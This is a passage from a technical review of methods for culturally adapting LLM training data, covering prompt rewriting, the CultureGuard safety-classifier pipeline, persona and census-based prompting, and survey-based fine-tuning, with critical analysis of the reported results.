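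The published scores also suggest that the models did not all answer the same questions. In every language, the baseline's MGSM score is a multiple of 0.5 percentage points, which fits a test of 200 questions, while the cultural model's is a multiple of 0.4, which fits 250. The 50 extra questions are very unlikely to explain the ten-point gain, but they make its exact size uncertain. On Global-MMLU, only the model trained on harder prompts has scores that are all multiples of 0.5. Its score of 54.5 probably comes from a smaller sample, which weakens the one exam-style result where cultural rewriting seems clearly better than harder prompts.

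General properties of the data, such as prompt length, could also explain some of the gains. In *Polyglot Teachers*, Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen (2026) used ten teacher models to generate data in six languages, then trained 240 student models on it. Prompt variety and length, together with response fluency and variety, predicted about two thirds of the variation in student performance. This result fits the gains from the harder prompts, which were almost five times as long as the translations. It explains the gains from the cultural prompts less well, because those prompts were only 16% longer and their answers were slightly shorter than the baseline's. None of the study's predictors measured cultural content, so it cannot rule out a cultural effect. The jump in mathematics performance after the light cultural edits remains unexplained.

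A control experiment could separate the explanations. Developers could rewrite German prompts just as heavily, but for life in Greece, and train another copy of the model on them. If that copy did as well on German exams as the one trained on prompts adapted to Germany, the benefit would come from rewriting in general.

Even a clear cultural effect might not carry over to Indonesia. All 12 languages are spoken in Europe, and results varied among them. On the local exams, cultural rewriting raised scores by 6.9 points in Spanish and 0.7 in German, but lowered them by 1.2 in Basque. Gemma 3 27B was the best teacher on average in Miranda and colleagues' comparison, but it scored 1.66 in German, 0.21 in Indonesian and 0.15 in Arabic, on a scale where 0 is average.

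The same model, Gemma, rewrote the prompts, answered them and graded the quality of the data, so an error about Latvian life could pass through all three steps. The instructions also named a language but not a country, so they didn't specify whether to adapt a Spanish prompt for someone in Madrid or Lima.

Mora and colleagues describe each rewriting pass as moving the prompts closer to what users of the language ask. They checked the prompts for fluency, diversity, difficulty and quality, but did not compare the rewritten prompts with questions from real Latvian or Welsh users. Because every prompt starts as an English one, the method also cannot include topics that English-speaking users never raise.

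### Adapting safety data

NVIDIA's *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to safety. It builds training data for a guard model, a classifier that labels prompts and responses as safe or harmful so that a chatbot can block the harmful ones. The pipeline converts an English dataset into Arabic, German, Spanish, French, Hindi, Japanese, Thai and Chinese, and needs no human annotators.

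1. **Sorting.** A Llama-based model labels each example as general or as specific to a culture. A request for help with robbing a house counts as general, while a request for a joke about Jews counts as specific. These labels matched GPT-4o's in 95% of cases.
2. **Adapting.** Mixtral 8x22B rewrites the specific examples, still in English, for the target culture. It changes names, places, festivals, food and clothing but must keep the theme, the intent and the level of harm. For India, the joke about Jews becomes a joke about Sardars (a term for Sikh men). The team chose Mixtral partly because it does not refuse to rewrite harmful text.
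3. **Checking the label.** Four models vote on whether the adapted example is safe. It stays in the dataset only if the majority agrees with the label on the original.
4. **Translating.** Google Translate converts the examples into the target language.
5. **Filtering.** The pipeline translates each example back into English and discards it if its safety label has changed. A model judge also removes poor translations.

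The finished dataset has 386,661 examples, including the English ones and generated attempts to trick a chatbot into unsafe answers. To isolate the effect of adaptation, Joshi and colleagues compared a guard model trained on adapted data with one trained only on translated data. They used the F1 score for harmful content, which combines the share of harmful items that a model flags with the share of flagged items that are harmful.

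Adaptation raised the average score from 81.69 to 82.78. The gain was larger on the culture-specific prompts in the team's own test set, from 92.97 to 94.84, but those prompts came from the same pipeline as the training data. On RTP-LX, an outside benchmark of toxic prompts that people translated and annotated for culturally specific harm, the score fell from 90.39 to 89.87, and the Thai score fell by 2.6 points.

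Nearly half of the average gain came from PolyGuardPrompts, a general safety benchmark. The English score on it rose by 3.7 points, almost as much as the average gain across all nine languages, even though the pipeline does not adapt the English data. Results on XSafety, another general benchmark, are more encouraging, because scores rose by 3.0 points on average but barely changed in English. Adaptation seems to have helped the guard model a little, but there is only weak evidence that it learned more about what different societies find harmful.

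The rule in the third step makes such learning difficult. Suppose the English data contains a harmless request for a speech criticising the president, and Mixtral turns it into a request for a speech criticising the king of Thailand. If the voting models label the new request harmful, the pipeline discards the example. If they label it safe, the example stays and trains the guard model to treat the two speeches as equally harmless. So an example where Thai and American judgements differ can never enter the data with a Thai label.

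For *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), native speakers from seven Southeast Asian countries wrote and labelled safety examples. In Thailand, insulting the royal family is a crime but criticising it is legal, and some annotators considered criticism safe while others did not. Annotators disagreed more on cultural items than on general ones, so the team added a third label, "sensitive", for items without a clear majority.

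Existing guard models did badly on this kind of material. In English, Llama Guard 3 8B scored 92.1 out of 100 at classifying general responses but 67.1 on responses about things that people in a particular country should not do. The model was missing information about the customs, which better translation would not supply.

The fixed label lets Joshi and colleagues reuse an existing set of labels in eight languages without paying anyone to judge the examples again, and most requests for help with burglary or malware don't need to be judged separately for each culture. They acknowledge that some adaptations were superficial, others left the text unchanged, and a fixed list of harms may miss those specific to one culture. GPT-4o rated the quality of the adaptations 3.74 out of 5 on average. Other developers avoid the single label by training safety filters on separate scores for each culture.

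### Replacing names or changing the situation

Both pipelines look for visible cultural references, such as festivals, foods or places, and the question about the father contains none. CultureGuard's sorting step would probably label it as general, and little in Gemma's instructions would lead it to change the question. But the question still relies on many assumptions about who decides and what the choices are. A developer who insisted on a local version could get either of the last two versions in this table.

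| Version | Prompt | What the answer must deal with |
|---|---|---|
| Translated | My mother died last year, and my father is 78 and not coping alone. Should I move him into a care home? | Whether he needs a home, and which one |
| Names replaced | Ibu died last year, and Bapak is 78 and not coping alone in Surabaya. Should I move him into a *panti jompo*? | The same |
| Situation changed | Bapak is 78 and not coping since Ibu died. My eldest brother says he should live with me, but we have two bedrooms and I work shifts. My siblings might share the cost of a live-in helper. How do I raise this without seeming to refuse? | Who decides, what each sibling owes, and how to disagree with a brother |

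The second prompt uses the Indonesian words for mother, father and care home, but a teacher could answer it by translating the old checklist. The third prompt makes the checklist useless because the siblings are now part of the decision, and duty is something to work out with them instead of a feeling to manage.

Sometimes the names are the same and only the custom differs. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-Guard*, give the example of Songkran, the new year festival that Thailand and Myanmar share. The Buddhist bathing ritual comes at the start of the festival in Myanmar and at the end in Thailand, so instructions that suit one country are inappropriate in the other. Replacing festival names would not fix this. The team instead generated safety examples from lists of local topics, using a persona from the relevant country. Thirty-two native speakers checked samples and rated about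 80% as high quality and 8% as poor.

Developers can directly tell the model to change the situation. In *DialogPII*, Roller, Czehmann and colleagues (2026) did this for a dataset used to train software to find personal information in conversations. Their English dialogues, which include emergency calls and therapy sessions, are set in British cities, and they told the model to adapt the situation to everyday life in the target country.

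The model may fill in the new situation from its own idea of the place. The third prompt breaks the rule in Mora and colleagues' instructions against inventing cultural references. That rule is there for good reason, because if every Indonesian prompt gains a commanding eldest brother and a dutiful daughter, the rewriting replaces an English assumption with a stereotype. Many people in Surabaya have no siblings, or have already agreed with their siblings on a care home and want to compare prices. The plain translation is the better prompt for them.

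Both pipelines produce one rewrite per prompt, which cannot cover that range. A developer could keep the translation and add several versions with different families, incomes and disagreements, then ask people in Indonesia which ones they recognise. Starting from local documents would reduce the guesswork further. Each new version also needs new answers and a new preference label, because the old label applies to answers to a different question.

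## Asking the model to answer as someone from a culture

In cultural prompting, a developer names a country or culture in the teacher model's instructions and leaves the question unchanged. This can take as little as one extra line of text, so it is one of the easiest corrections to apply.

### From one line to a full profile

The shortest instructions only name a country. Wedgwood and colleagues compared three of these: telling the model that the user came from a country, asking it to answer as if it came from there, and asking it to predict how someone from there would answer. Yao and colleagues asked for the values and norms "widely shared" in a culture and told the model to avoid stereotypes. Dey, Khanter and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?*, used a more detailed prompt. It told the model to imagine growing up in a country and following its traditions,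 and it named two of them. GPT-4o extracted these two from academic articles, and two people raised in each country checked them.

A persona describes one person instead of a typical member of the culture. Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025), in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, gave models the region, age, gender, marital status, household size, education, occupation and social class of real survey respondents. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) lists nine common types of persona prompt, which differ in how they assign the role (a direct "You are", a third-person description or an interview) and how they convey the person's demographic group (a phrase such as "a Hispanic woman", a list of attributes, or only a name such as "Ms. Garcia").

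Yao and colleagues sampled the same cultural prompt up to 20 times per question, so the answers varied only by chance. When they used demographic profiles, they took one answer per profile, so the answers could also vary because the profiles differed.

### Turning the output into training examples

Suppose the teacher takes on the persona of a 38-year-old shift worker in Surabaya to answer the question about the father. The developer can delete the persona and save only the question and answer, so that the new model learns to answer this way without the instruction. But the new model may answer everyone this way unless the example also shows where the answer applies, such as by being in Indonesian or mentioning the country.

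A model answering as a persona may also say what the persona would do instead of advising the user. The shift worker may reply that she would take her own father in, but a chatbot has no family and has to help someone else decide. The developer can avoid this by making the persona the person who asks. The teacher model writes the question she would bring to a chatbot, then answers it as an ordinary assistant. This adds local detail to the prompt, but the answer may still be the same checklist as before.

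### Why a label brings out stereotypes

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) points out that a prompt naming only a country makes the model rely on associations from its training. Those associations come from text that contains the label. A woman in Surabaya messaging her brother about their father's medicine has no reason to call anyone Indonesian. The word is more common in travel guides, news for foreign readers, and explanations of what "Indonesian families" are like. Some of this text comes from outsiders and some from Indonesians addressing outsiders.

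The label therefore probably biases the teacher towards whatever people find worth explaining about Indonesia, the same problem Zhou and colleagues saw in collections of cultural facts.

The errors Wedgwood and colleagues found fit this account. When GPT-5.4 predicted survey answers by country, it ranked countries by religiosity roughly correctly. On trust in institutions, it failed to predict China's unusually high level and greatly overstated India's. It also predicted that Argentines and Colombians would be more optimistic about science and technology than the world average, but they are less optimistic. A country's reputation abroad includes how religious its people are, but usually not how much they trust the courts or the civil service.

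Telling the model to avoid stereotypes doesn't solve this. Yao and colleagues included that instruction in their cultural prompt, and the answers still matched perceived expectations better than personal values. This may be partly because the same sentence of the prompt asked for widely shared norms.

### CLCA: learning from simulated conversations

Liu and colleagues wanted models to learn from behavior as well as stated values. In their method, CLCA, a large model acts out everyday scenes between people from one culture, and a smaller model trains on the transcripts. The idea comes from research on cultural learning, according to which people acquire a culture by imitating others, being taught, and working out what others intend.

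The team used GPT-4 to move existing role-play scenarios to China, Germany, the United Kingdom, Mexico or Japan by changing the names, jobs, settings and goals, so a bar in London could become a teahouse in Suzhou. The team also generated new scenes from two collections of social norms. Each scene had two characters with a name, age, gender, occupation and private goal, and Llama 3.1 70B played both. Llama's instructions described the culture in phrases derived from Hofstede's dimensions and a two-dimensional map of values that draws on the World Values Survey. China, for example, was "highly hierarchical" and "moderately collective".

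The team ran each of 1,056 scenarios twice. GPT-4 judged every conversation for general quality and cultural fit, then criticised its own judgements, and the team discarded the conversations that GPT-4 confidently marked as bad. This left 509 conversations, including 143 British ones but only 69 Japanese ones, although the two countries had started with similar numbers of scenarios.

A model then labelled each turn with the speaker's intention and, where it was confident, a cultural reason for it. In one Chinese example, a 35-year-old shopping-mall guard tells a 45-year-old tourist where the restroom is and offers to escort him there. The model labelled the offer as a customary sign of respect towards an older person. Without the names and the label, little in this exchange would show that it takes place in China.

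The smaller models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, were trained in English to generate each character's lines and to state the intention behind a turn.

For the test, Liu and colleagues used 44 World Values Survey questions on social values and norms. The models answered as 1,000 real respondents from each country. The main measure compares the share of model answers choosing each option, $P_i(k)$, with the share of respondents choosing it, $Q_i(k)$, across $M$ questions:

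$$D=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{k}P_i(k)\log\frac{P_i(k)}{Q_i(k)}$$

$D$ is 0 when the two distributions match. If people split evenly between two options and the model always picks the same one, $D$ is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, along with the share of answers that exactly matched the respondent's.

| Training data | Divergence ($D$) | Exact matches |
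|---|---|---|
| None | 0.601 | 31.6% |
| Conversations about mathematics | 0.582 | 32.6% |
| Conversations about cultural facts from Wikipedia | 0.601 | 32.4% |
| Intentions only | 0.604 | 31.2% |
| Social conversations only | 0.570 | 34.5% |
| Conversations and intentions, unfiltered | 0.564 | 36.1% |
| Conversations and intentions, filtered | 0.511 | 39.7% |

Training on cultural facts had almost no effect, which suggests that a model can learn about a country's customs without getting closer to its people's values. The full method clearly did better.

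However, conversations about mathematics produced more than half the drop in divergence that social conversations produced on their own. The large gain came only when the team added the intentions, and 30% to 53% of these, depending on the country, contained a cultural explanation like the one about the guard. So a good part of what the small model learned may be the large model's generalisations about each culture.

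Survey gains may be a poor measure of how realistic the data is. Germany's divergence fell the most, from 0.672 to 0.494, but German raters accepted only 61% of the cultural explanations they checked, the lowest share of the five countries. Japanese raters accepted 92%. The check covered only five conversations per country, and raters sometimes disagreed sharply about the same material, with one calling it excellent and another calling it impossible for the culture.

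The survey test is also partly circular, because the map of values that guided the role-play draws on the same survey. None of the comparisons tests a model trained on one country's conversations against respondents from another country. If a model trained only on the Mexican conversations had moved just as close to Japanese respondents, the benefit would have little to do with Mexican or Japanese culture.

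The effects on other models were mostly smaller. Divergence fell by about 0.04 for two small Qwen models, barely changed for Mistral 7B, and rose slightly for Qwen 2.5 7B. Before any training, Qwen 2.5 7B already matched the respondents better than the trained Llama model, with a divergence of 0.482 and 44.1% exact matches, so switching from Llama to Qwen 2.5 7B would have helped more than applying the whole pipeline to Llama.

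An earlier system, *CulturePark* (2024), had characters from different cultures talk to each other. It produced 41,000 training samples on norms, opinions and customs, which its developers used to train a separate model for each culture. On 26 content-moderation tasks, these models outperformed GPT-4 in five cultures. Conversations across cultures can reveal disagreements, but each character also has to explain itself to a foreigner, and people tend to describe their culture in generalities when they do that.

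### Personas built from census statistics

When models fill in a persona's details, they tend to produce some kinds of people more often than others. In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) used gpt-oss-20B to write 93,312 personas, one for every combination of ten cultural variables such as religiosity, trust and national pride. The model gave each persona a plausible country and occupation. Most of the personas came from North America and Europe, and the United States was the most common country. Ages clustered between 30 and 49, and 21% of the personas worked in education or academia.

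NVIDIA uses population statistics to avoid this. *Designing Nemotron-Personas* describes about 53 million personas for seven countries. A statistical model trained on census tables and other public data draws each person's age, sex, education, occupation, marital status and location. It draws these attributes jointly so that they are consistent with each other. For example, a young child is not given a profession or a spouse. A separate step adds five personality scores.

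A language model then writes the person's cultural background, skills, ambitions and hobbies, followed by nine short descriptions covering areas such as work, health, travel and food. It is instructed to convey cultural heritage through practices and traditions, never mentioning it directly. So although the number of 62-year-old electricians comes from the census, the model generates whatever is culturally distinctive about each of them. Asking for practices and traditions also makes the model more likely to use the surface markers that are easiest to imitate.

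NVIDIA mostly uses the personas to represent a model's users. It uses them to create simulated users who give a model tasks that involve software tools, and to generate prompts for general chat and safety training. The simulated users in the tool-use data for Nemotron 3 Super came from the American personas. NVIDIA also used Japanese personas for a small Japanese model, which reached first place on a Japanese leaderboard, though that ranking doesn't show how much the personas contributed.

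Census marginals, the totals for one characteristic at a time, don't show how characteristics combine. If half the adults in a city live with a parent and half work shifts, the share who do both could be anything from 0 to 50%. NVIDIA's statistical model uses known relationships between characteristics but fills the remaining gaps with assumptions. NVIDIA's *Nemotron Personas (en_US)* (2025) treats occupation as independent of location once education, age and sex are known. *Nemotron Personas (ja_JP)* treats occupation as independent of education, given prefecture and sex. Under this assumption, a woman in Osaka who never went to university is as likely to be a doctor as one who did, unless a later check removes such personas. NVIDIA (2025) also left religion out of the Indian dataset, although religion could matter a great deal to family life in India.

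Better census data would not solve the main problem. Let $w(p)$ be the share of persona $p$ in the data. The answers to a question $x$ then follow

$$P_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)=\sum_p w(p)\,P_{\text{teacher}}(y\mid x,p)$$

A census can correct the weights $w(p)$, but the teacher model still generates each person's answer. Suppose 40% of adult children in an Indonesian city work shifts, and half of them would take in an ageing father, compared with 80% of the others. Overall, 68% would take him in. If the teacher generates answers in which 95% of each group would do so because they are Indonesian, the training data will show 95% instead of 68%, however accurate the census weights are.

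### Whether detail adds variety

Longer persona descriptions seem likely to produce more varied data. *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) tested this with 100 creative-writing prompts and 100 personas from PersonaHub, a large collection written by language models. Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 answered every prompt as every persona, first with the full description and then with only its opening clause. For example, a PR manager with expertise in press releases for influencers became "a PR manager".

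The personas changed the wording of the answers a little, and the extra detail in the full version added almost nothing. One measure was the compression ratio, which is higher for more repetitive text. For DeepSeek-V3, it was 2.36 without a persona, 2.30 with the short version and 2.27 with the full one. Llama's ratio fell from 2.77 to 2.71 with either version. A measure designed to capture similarity in meaning was 0.58 for DeepSeek-V3 in all three conditions.

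Prompts that models wrote as personas were also more repetitive than human-written ones. The ratio was 2.84 for instruction-following prompts from PersonaHub and 3.20 for similar prompts in the Tulu 3 data, but only 2.58 and 2.47 for two human-written sets. So having a persona ask the questions does not guarantee that they will be varied. The study covered only English, and its personas were mostly defined by their jobs, so cultural profiles might produce more variety.

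Detailed prompts seem more useful in surveys. In the study by Liu and colleagues, full demographic profiles brought six of seven untrained models closer to the distribution of human answers than a single prompt naming the culture did. But a thousand different profiles will spread answers out more than one repeated prompt, whether or not the answer for each profile is right. Profiles produced more exact matches for Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, but slightly fewer for Llama 3.1 8B.

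Specifying a persona's values has a much stronger effect. The model that Greco and colleagues tested gave secular answers that emphasised self-expression when it had no persona, but with personas its answers covered a far wider area of the map of values than real countries do. However, the personas already specified matters such as trust, happiness and the importance of God, and the map is based on questions about those same matters. The result therefore shows that a model can act on values that a developer supplies, but not that it knows which values people in a given country hold.

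Greco and colleagues also compared the personas' answers to 36 questions with those of real people from the same continent, type of settlement and level of education. Agreement averaged 0.79, where 1 is perfect. But the set of personas contained every combination of values in equal numbers, unlike any real population. The measure is probably too lenient to show that personas are realistic, since such an artificial population can score 0.79.

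Any extra text in a prompt can change the answer, so a fair test needs to compare cultural details with irrelevant text. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) compared demographic details with irrelevant information in prompts for rating tasks. The irrelevant information also changed the ratings substantially, in some cases more than the demographic details did, but only the demographic details produced systematic shifts. A large change after adding "from Indonesia" is therefore weak evidence that the model has drawn on information about Indonesia.

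### Personas compared with writing in the language

A developer can have a model answer in Korean instead of telling it to imagine a Korean speaker. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026) compares these approaches using 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an English-language advice forum. It tests eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, in 12 languages besides English.

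For native-language generation, the researchers translated each question into the target language, had the model answer in that language, and translated the answer back into English. For the persona, they kept the question in English, told the model it was a native speaker of the target language, and asked for an answer in English. In a separate task, the models chose whether to confront the other person (or go to someone in authority), withdraw, or redirect the issue, for example through a mediator or a compromise.

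| Method | Confront | Redirect | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no persona | 34.1% | 52.0% | 13.9% |
| Native-speaker persona, in English | 32.3% | 53.4% | 14.3% |
| Native language | 28.8% | 57.6% | 13.5% |

The persona reproduced about a third of the drop in confrontation and a quarter of the rise in redirection. A developer who used it as a shortcut would get advice much closer to the English default.

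The written advice differed too. Persona answers had a more positive tone and used more words about belonging and helping others, but they were less concrete, paid less attention to the relationship, and gave less help with planning or problem-solving. One question was about a boyfriend who responds to every criticism with "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5's answer in Korean suggested saying that the feedback was meant to help the relationship and was not an attack. The Korean-speaker persona's answer told him to take responsibility and stop defending himself.

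Won and Hu tried other wordings of the persona, excluded questions with weaker translations, and added a second model judge. The main differences remained. But they did not compare either kind of answer with advice from real speakers, and they caution against treating the results as evidence about language communities.

Some evidence suggests that culture doesn't explain the whole gap. The differences in concreteness and attention to relationships were smaller for Japanese, Korean and Chinese than for several European languages. If native-language answers differed because they captured local norms, we would expect the reverse. In the study's German and Dutch examples, the native-language answers are also longer, which leaves more room for planning and reassurance.

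Using the local language also doesn't reliably bring a model closer to local opinion. In the survey study by Wedgwood and colleagues, it moved three of the four models slightly further from the answers of people interviewed in that language. Won and Hu's results are a good reason not to replace native-language generation with a persona, but native speakers would have to compare the answers to tell which method is better.

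### When naming a country helps

The evidence for cultural prompting comes from survey results. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), Tao, Viberg, Baker and Kizilcec asked models to answer as an average person from a given country. Liu and colleagues report that this brought the models' values closer to that country's, but that such a method can work only if a model has already learned enough about the culture.

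Wedgwood and colleagues measured how much naming a country helps newer models, using 101 survey questions and 13 combinations of language and country. The first column of figures below gives the approximate distance between a model's default English answers and people's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other columns show how much each prompt reduced that distance.

| Model | Initial distance | User is from the country | Answer as someone from there | Predict someone's answer |
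|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Every model improved when it answered as someone from the country, but for GPT-5.4 this removed only about 9% of the distance, compared with 21% when it was asked for a prediction. Part of the remaining distance is unavoidable with only one answer per question. Gemini's best result excludes about a fifth of the questions because Gemini gave no usable answer to them.

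The gains were largest for countries where people's answers differ most from English-speaking defaults, including Jordan, Egypt, India and China. They were smallest for Britain, Canada and the United States, where Qwen's predictions moved further from people's answers. The models also did better on religion than on trust or democracy. They seem able to adjust for large, well-known differences, but they do poorly on small ones between similar countries.

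Models built for a particular language did not fix this. When asked to predict Arab respondents' answers, Jais-2-8B, an Arabic-focused model, moved 0.022 further from them, while the four general models moved 0.036 to 0.121 closer. Jais is probably much smaller than the general models, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of Arabic training data in itself.

For the question about the father, naming China or the Netherlands would probably shift a model's answer in the right direction, because attitudes to filial duty differ sharply between the two countries. Naming Germany instead of Britain might just add noise. In either case, the model couldn't learn from the country's name how these particular siblings could share the work.

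Since prediction worked at least as well as role-play for every model, a developer could split the task into two steps. The teacher would first predict how people in Surabaya are divided over caring for a parent and what reasons they give, then write advice that takes those reasons seriously without pretending to be from Surabaya. If survey figures exist, the developer can give the teacher those instead of asking it to predict them.

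## Building data from value surveys and local sources

A teacher model that predicts how people in Surabaya would answer still relies on what it learned in pretraining. Developers can instead give it outside evidence, such as survey responses or text people wrote in their own language. Surveys were an obvious starting point because the data is open, covers dozens of countries and already consists of questions with answers.

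### Expanding fifty survey questions

For *CultureLLM*, Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) started from 50 of the World Values Survey's 294 questions, including the one about adult children's duty to care for their parents. They defined nine cultures by language and gave each culture one answer per question, based on the average response. They averaged responses from Jordan and Iraq for Arabic, and from Mexico and Argentina for Spanish.

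Fifty examples are too few for training, so the team multiplied the questions and left the answers alone.

1. **Rewording.** GPT-4 writes several versions of each question. A program compares them with the original using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. It keeps five versions that are similar enough.
2. **Making templates.** The program marks words in each version that it could replace, such as nouns and adjectives.
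3. **Swapping words.** GPT-4 suggests synonyms that fit the context. The program inserts some of them, checks the similarity again and keeps two results per template.

This gives 50 × 5 × 2 = 500 new questions for each culture. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on the data cost about $6 per model. Fifty people rated how well a sample of the new questions kept the original meaning, and the average was 4.60 out of 5. But one published example changes the goal of making one's parents proud to bringing "vanity" to them, while keeping the same survey answer.

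Reducing a country's responses to a single answer is a bigger problem than the synonyms. Germans are split over whether people have a duty to care for their parents. If agreeing counts as 1, neither as 2 and disagreeing as 3, their average is about 1.9, which rounds to "neither". The German model would see that answer in eleven wordings and learn an opinion that only 15% of Germans expressed.

Li and colleagues tested their models on 59 datasets in the nine languages, mostly by asking whether a text was offensive, hateful, biased or spam. The separate models for each culture beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1% on average, and a single model trained on all nine cultures beat it by just over 4%. These tests don't measure people's values, but the researchers expected survey answers to help because attitudes and behavior agree, according to one psychological theory. However, Yao, Hwang and colleagues found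 that answers to a general values questionnaire predicted people's priorities in specific situations barely better than chance.

The published responses suggest a simpler reason for the gains, which is that the fine-tuned models gave definite answers more often. GPT-3.5 often responded with a request for more context or a call for respect on all sides, while the fine-tuned models gave a verdict. This difference can raise a model's score without any added knowledge of Turkey or Korea.

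### Adding descriptions and stories

Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, found some support for this explanation when they applied the same method to newer open models. They trained a separate adapter, a small set of added weights, for each of ten cultures. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B got better at detecting offensive language, but its share of unusable responses also fell from 20.1% to 14.7%. Three instruction-tuned models got slightly worse at the task.

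An adapter trained on Korean answers should do best on Korean texts if it has learned something about Korea. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, the adapter trained on Argentine and Mexican answers did best on the texts of eight of the ten cultures, including the Arabic, German and Turkish ones.

Adilazuarda and colleagues summarise such patterns in a distinctiveness score. If $M_{j,i}$ is the performance of culture $j$'s adapter on culture $i$'s texts, the score is

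$$C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{M_{i,i}}{\max_j M_{j,i}}$$

The score reaches 1 when no adapter beats the local one on any culture's texts. It also reaches 1 when all the adapters perform identically, so a high score may mean only that training barely changed the model.

The team then supplemented the survey data with Wikipedia articles, which describe each culture in general terms, and NormAd, a collection of social norms. NormAd gives rules of etiquette with short stories. In one British story, Elena texts her friend Tom before visiting and asks when she should leave, and the model has to decide whether her behavior was acceptable. Each cell below shows the distinctiveness score, then the F1 score (out of 100) on offensive language.

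| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 30.0 | – / 40.4 | – / 49.1 |
| Survey | 0.76 / 29.6 | 0.81 / 39.2 | 0.92 / 48.1 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 / 31.2 | 0.80 / 37.3 | 0.90 / 46.0 |
| Survey and NormAd | 0.89 / 40.9 | 0.83 / 40.0 | 0.94 / 47.7 |
| All three | 0.76 / 38.2 | 0.73 / 37.9 | 0.86 / 44.1 |

Adilazuarda and colleagues call the improvement in distinctiveness consistent, but only NormAd raised the score for all three models. Wikipedia raised it for one, and the full combination raised it for none. NormAd greatly improved Llama's performance on offensive language, but Gemma and Qwen still did slightly worse with it than with no training. NormAd's stories about acceptable behavior also resemble the test more closely than survey questions do, so Llama may have learned the task rather than the cultures.

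The survey data also helped Llama answer questions that have little to do with values. After training on NormAd alone, Llama gave unusable responses to 72% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Mixing in the survey questions eliminated this problem, probably because they gave the model practice at choosing an option.

### Training on individual answers

Averaging survey answers removes disagreement before training begins. Training on individual respondents' answers, as Zhang and colleagues did in *Aligned but Flattened*, could avoid this.

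The study used 31 World Values Survey items, such as trust in immigrants, interest in politics and attendance at religious services, in 14 countries. The training data came from 20 people per country. Each item was worded in three ways, which gave 24,324 examples after missing answers were removed. The test data came from 80 other people per country. Six open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters received each person's country, region, age, sex, class, education and marital status, and had to answer as that person. The team trained a second version of each model without the American and Australian respondents.

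Fine-tuning raised all six models' agreement with the real respondents by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. But the difference between their answers for different countries fell sharply, leaving it much further below the human figure of 37.9.

| Model | Before | All 14 countries | Without US and Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
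| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

Most of the gain seems to come from majority anchoring, in which a model gives the most common human answer to nearly everyone. Before training, the models chose that answer 39% to 42% of the time. Afterwards, most chose it more than 50% of the time, which was the human rate. People used 3.6 different options per question on average, while the fine-tuned models used 1.1 to 1.7. So for many questions, the models gave a Nigerian student and a retired New Zealander the same answer.

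On some ordered scales, the models gave answers near the middle instead. In one comparison, about 54% of people trusted people of another nationality "somewhat", 27% did not trust them very much, and 15% did not trust them at all. Nearly every fine-tuned model chose "do not trust very much" for every persona. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is a safe choice because it is close to most people's answers. But the majority answer would have scored higher on their measure, 0.79 against 0.74.

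The choice of training respondents may have contributed. The team deliberately selected people with varied answers, and across all the four-option questions, each option made up 21% to 29% of the training answers. This may have obscured the most common answer to a particular question. The percentages in the trust example are also consistent with counts from just 26 people, so the example may not represent the whole sample.

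The temperature setting, which controls randomness, affects the interpretation even more. The researchers set it to zero, so a model always gave its most probable answer. Suppose a model has correctly learned that 60% of people like a persona would say yes to a question and the rest would say no. At temperature zero, it says yes for all of them, so its answers look completely flattened even though its probabilities match the population. Age and education predict opinions only weakly, so even an ideal model would often give the same answer for everyone in a country. The human figure, by contrast, includes ordinary disagreement between individuals.

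This can't explain everything, because the most common answer about religious services is almost certainly different in Nigeria and China, and an ideal model would reflect that even at temperature zero. A difference of 0.5 means that Gemma gave practically the same answers for every country. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the models flattened differences between countries, but much weaker evidence that they lost the range of opinion within each one. Sampling repeatedly or reading the probabilities directly would show whether they did.

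Zhang and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning harms minorities, but their evidence is mixed. They base this on the Nigerian group whose answers the models matched worst. After training on all 14 countries, agreement with this group rose for three models and fell for three. It fell for all six only when the American and Australian data was missing, which is hard to explain as the effect of a Western majority.

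The researchers propose that a low-rank bias causes the flattening. A low-rank change to a model's weights can shift its internal state in only a few independent directions. If training favours such changes, moving every persona towards the majority will reduce the error quickly but leave little capacity for finer distinctions between groups. To look for this bias, the researchers recorded the 100 most active neurons in each layer for each question. In most cases, fewer than 10% of the neurons that were active before training were still in the active set afterwards, and the newly active set was much smaller than the old one.

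However, the number of active neurons only roughly approximates rank. A model might also need fewer neurons because it gives everyone the same answer, in which case the flattening would cause the narrowing. Zhang and colleagues present the analysis as an interpretation, not proof of a cause.

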